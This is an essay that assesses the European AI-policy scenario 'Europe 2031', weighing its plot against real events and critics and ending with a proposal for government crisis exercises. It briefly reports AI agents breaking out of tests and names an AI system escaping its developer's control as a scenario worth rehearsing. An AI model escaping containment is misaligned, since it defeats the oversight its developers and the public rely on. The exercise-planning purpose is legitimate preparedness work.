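*Europe 2031* appeared on 11 June 2026, the day before the American export order. Juijn wanted the 18,000-word story to "wake up the European continent", according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Its seven writers, including Judith Dada, are AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. They worked mostly in their free time and took no money from the AI industry. On the project's website, Europe 2031 (2026), they describe the story as a future plausible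 enough for Europeans to take very seriously, not a prediction.

The main character of Europe 2031, Caroline Dubois, is a trade official at the Commission who cannot convince her superiors that AI is about to transform the economy. Her friend Christian Vogt runs an AI company in San Francisco and sends her sceptical text messages. According to Europe 2031, everything up to June 2026 really happened, apart from these two people's lives. From August 2026 the story is speculation, with three invented companies: Atlas in the United States, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China.

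The summary of *Europe 2031* lists the mistakes Europe had already made by June, starting with the lesson it drew from DeepSeek's R1 and the €200 billion it announced in Paris. When GPT-5 disappointed, European sceptics took it as proof of a bubble, just as coding agents were starting to automate programming in Silicon Valley. Most European civil servants could not use the best models at work. Europe then had no right of access to Mythos, and it responded with a sovereignty package meant to attract €200 billion by 2036. According to the *Europe 2031* story, the largest American cloud companies were spending about four times as much in 2026 alone.

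*Europe 2031* separates fact from fiction less clearly than it suggests. The summits, models and sums of money are real, but the evidence that officials misjudged AI comes largely from Caroline's fictional colleagues. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe called the portrait unfair and said that Commission staff understand the technology well (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*). The claim that Commission staff used outdated models is better supported, since Grimm's private conversations also indicated that they were doing so in late 2025. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Schaefer that European policymakers had dismissed competition at the frontier too quickly.

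### From a slogan to a lost continent

The invented part begins with the German chancellor and his French and Commission counterparts realising, after a trip to San Francisco, that Europe must act. Technical advisers want them to suspend most regulation of data centres, while political advisers warn that voters would punish them for it. The leaders choose the more popular plan, and Europe has less to bargain with in each later crisis.

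| Date in the story | What happens | Europe's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | France and Germany back a rule that critical public services must use only European cloud and AI by 2032 | They make no plan for European models staying behind |
| June 2027 | A Chinese open model as capable as Mythos sets off a ransomware wave, and Washington and Beijing then ban such models | Public bodies that switched early to European suppliers have weaker defences |
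| May 2028 | Washington forces the Dutch to stop ASML's remaining sales of older machines to China | Other member states offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return |
| November 2028 | The Commission starts a €20 billion AI fund, and France pays €15 billion for 17% of Helios | Leaders put more money into a failing plan |
| April 2029 | Washington limits how much frontier AI each group of countries can use, which halves Europe's supply | Member states cannot agree to retaliate |
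| 2030 | American companies buy struggling European manufacturers, and French debt spirals | Europe has adopted AI slowly and not reformed its labour laws |
| March 2031 | Washington demands control of ASML | Europe has no other leverage left |

The story ends with European leaders in Washington, choosing between an American protectorate, dependence on China and isolation.

Some of the story's early steps can already be compared with events. In the story, Washington formally rations European access to frontier models in 2029, because a shortage of compute lets American companies replace European customers at no cost. The real US government cut off Fable 5 the day after publication, as an emergency measure. The story also has the Commission charging an American developer under the AI Act in autumn 2026, and the real Commission was reportedly about to open proceedings against two in December.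 The story does not include AI agents breaking out of tests, which OpenAI disclosed less than six weeks after publication.

Other steps in the story have not happened. The fictional Frontier AI Initiative receives €2 billion in September 2026, while the real one was still taking expert advice in July. More importantly, the Commission's real cloud proposal would keep most of the market open to like-minded partners, so the European-only rule, which causes much of the harm in the story, is further from reality than the cut-off.

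### The strong and weak links

The spread of dangerous capabilities is the best-supported step. ENISA's July estimate implies that open-weight models will match Mythos between April and July 2027, and the fictional Chinese model appears in June 2027. It is also realistic that the organisations with the weakest defences would suffer most.

The story's explanation of who suffers is less convincing. Public bodies that bought only European AI pay the ransoms because Helios's model is worse than the attackers'. But the attackers' model is free to download, so a hospital could also use it for defence unless the rule forbade Chinese software. The harm comes from a rule strict enough to exclude open foreign models, not from having a European supplier. The rule also becomes law too quickly, nine months after it is proposed, which is far faster than the AI Act. In the website's summary, the same rule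 is still a proposal in 2027.

China's ban on open models is the weakest step in the story. *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, the fullest critique of the story, calls the ban a plot device, because good open models would give Europe a way out. China uses open models to spread its technology around the world, so a ban would mean giving up one of its best competitive tools. Its draft export controls are also lenient toward open-source releases, although some Chinese developers have become less open on their own.

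The failed vote on retaliation is politically believable, but the countries that withhold support in the scenario could not block it. The Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the three Baltic states vote against, and Italy abstains. These seven countries have about 28% of the EU's population, so the other 20 governments would still form a qualified majority. The vote would fail if one more large country, such as Spain, withheld its support, which a government that feared American retaliation could easily do.

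The growth figures in *Europe 2031* are not enough to explain its economic collapse. In August 2028 the European economy is growing by 1.6% a year and the American one by 3.8%. If that gap persisted until March 2031, the American economy would pull ahead by only about another 6%. Europe's crisis therefore also depends on profits moving to American companies that European governments cannot tax, unemployment rising, and the AI boom pushing up interest rates. Each is possible, but in the story it takes all of them together to bring down the euro.

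### Five recommendations and their critics

The writers end with Europe 2031's five recommendations:

- Build tens of gigawatts of compute on European soil, in partnership with American companies, and secure access to their models in return.
- Form a small coalition of middle powers to bargain together.
- Reform labour markets along the lines of Danish "flexicurity", in which firms can dismiss workers fairly easily while the state pays for income support and retraining.
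- Expand robotics and industrial AI, open industrial data to European developers, and screen foreign purchases of manufacturers.
- Offer voters a positive vision of AI, which the writers admit they have not worked out themselves.

The first drew the most criticism. Von Thun objects in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* that American companies already control about 70% of Europe's cloud computing, and that more American data centres would make it easier for Washington to cripple the European economy. Juijn answered in Schaefer's article that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to a data centre, but only if it stood on European soil. That would threaten the company's investment, but it would not keep a model running for European users.

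Frederike adds that the proposal is much larger than it sounds. If Europe hosted the proposed 15% of the world's AI compute in 2031, it would have about 55 gigawatts, against roughly 2 today. Running at full power all year, these data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours, more than Germany's electricity consumption in 2024. Data centres do not do this in practice, so the figure is an upper limit, but even half of it would be a severe strain. Frederike also notes that the middle powers meant to bargain alongside Europe would compete with it for the same chips and investment.

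The deeper objection is to planning from a single story. *Europe 2031* dramatises the risk of ignoring a real danger, but not the risk of spending hundreds of billions on a danger that never arrives. Von Thun illustrates the second risk with an equally vivid story that leads to the opposite policy. In it, Europe borrows heavily to subsidise American data centres, the AI bubble bursts, and Washington then cuts off cloud services in a dispute over Greenland.

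The critics also rely on uncertain assumptions. Frederike assumes that open models will stay three to four months behind the frontier on average, but the lag is longer on private tests, which matter more for a bank under attack. Von Thun argues that American AI companies could not survive without the European market, but the calculation behind this claim assumes the loss of every allied market, not just Europe's.

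Other experts would direct the money elsewhere. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that Europe should build on its strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models rather than host American companies, which would give it a false sense of security. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced technology, warned that copying the American race would make AI less safe. The writers share the concern about safety but argue that a Europe without leverage could not make anyone else's AI safer.

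In *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026) accept the story's warning but offer a more modest plan, defining sovereignty as keeping the ability to choose. They propose that contracts for critical technology should guarantee continued access, let customers move to another supplier, and provide fallback access to essential parts of a service if the supplier withdraws it, with real penalties for failure. They admit that being a large customer helps little when a government acts on security grounds. A fallback that a European customer already holds would still work in that case, and it is worth paying for in most futures, including those in which the rest of the story never happens.

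The story may already have had some effect. Frederike writes that within weeks the talk in closed meetings moved from sovereignty to obtaining frontier models at any cost. This is one participant's impression, and the June order alone could have caused the change. Whatever its influence, policymakers should use the story to test their plans rather than treat it as a forecast.

### Exercises

Governments normally test plans by acting out a crisis. No European government appears to have publicly reported an exercise about a sudden foreign advance in AI, a loss of access to a model, or an AI system that escaped its developer's control. Security ministries often keep such exercises secret, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none has taken place. Existing exercises could be adapted, such as Cyber Europe, a simulated large-scale cyberattack that ENISA organises every two years. The 2024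 exercise centred on the energy sector.

The June order would make a good script for an exercise, because the facts are known and the real response was slow. The letter reached Anthropic at 11:21 on a Friday night, Brussels time. Players from the Commission, ENISA, national governments and a few hospitals and banks would have to find out who depended on the model, reach someone in Washington who could grant an exemption, and move critical users to a substitute. Britain should take part, since its institute would probably know the most about the model. The organisers should not tell the players how long the cut-off will last, so that governments also have to decide in the first week whether to start training a new model.
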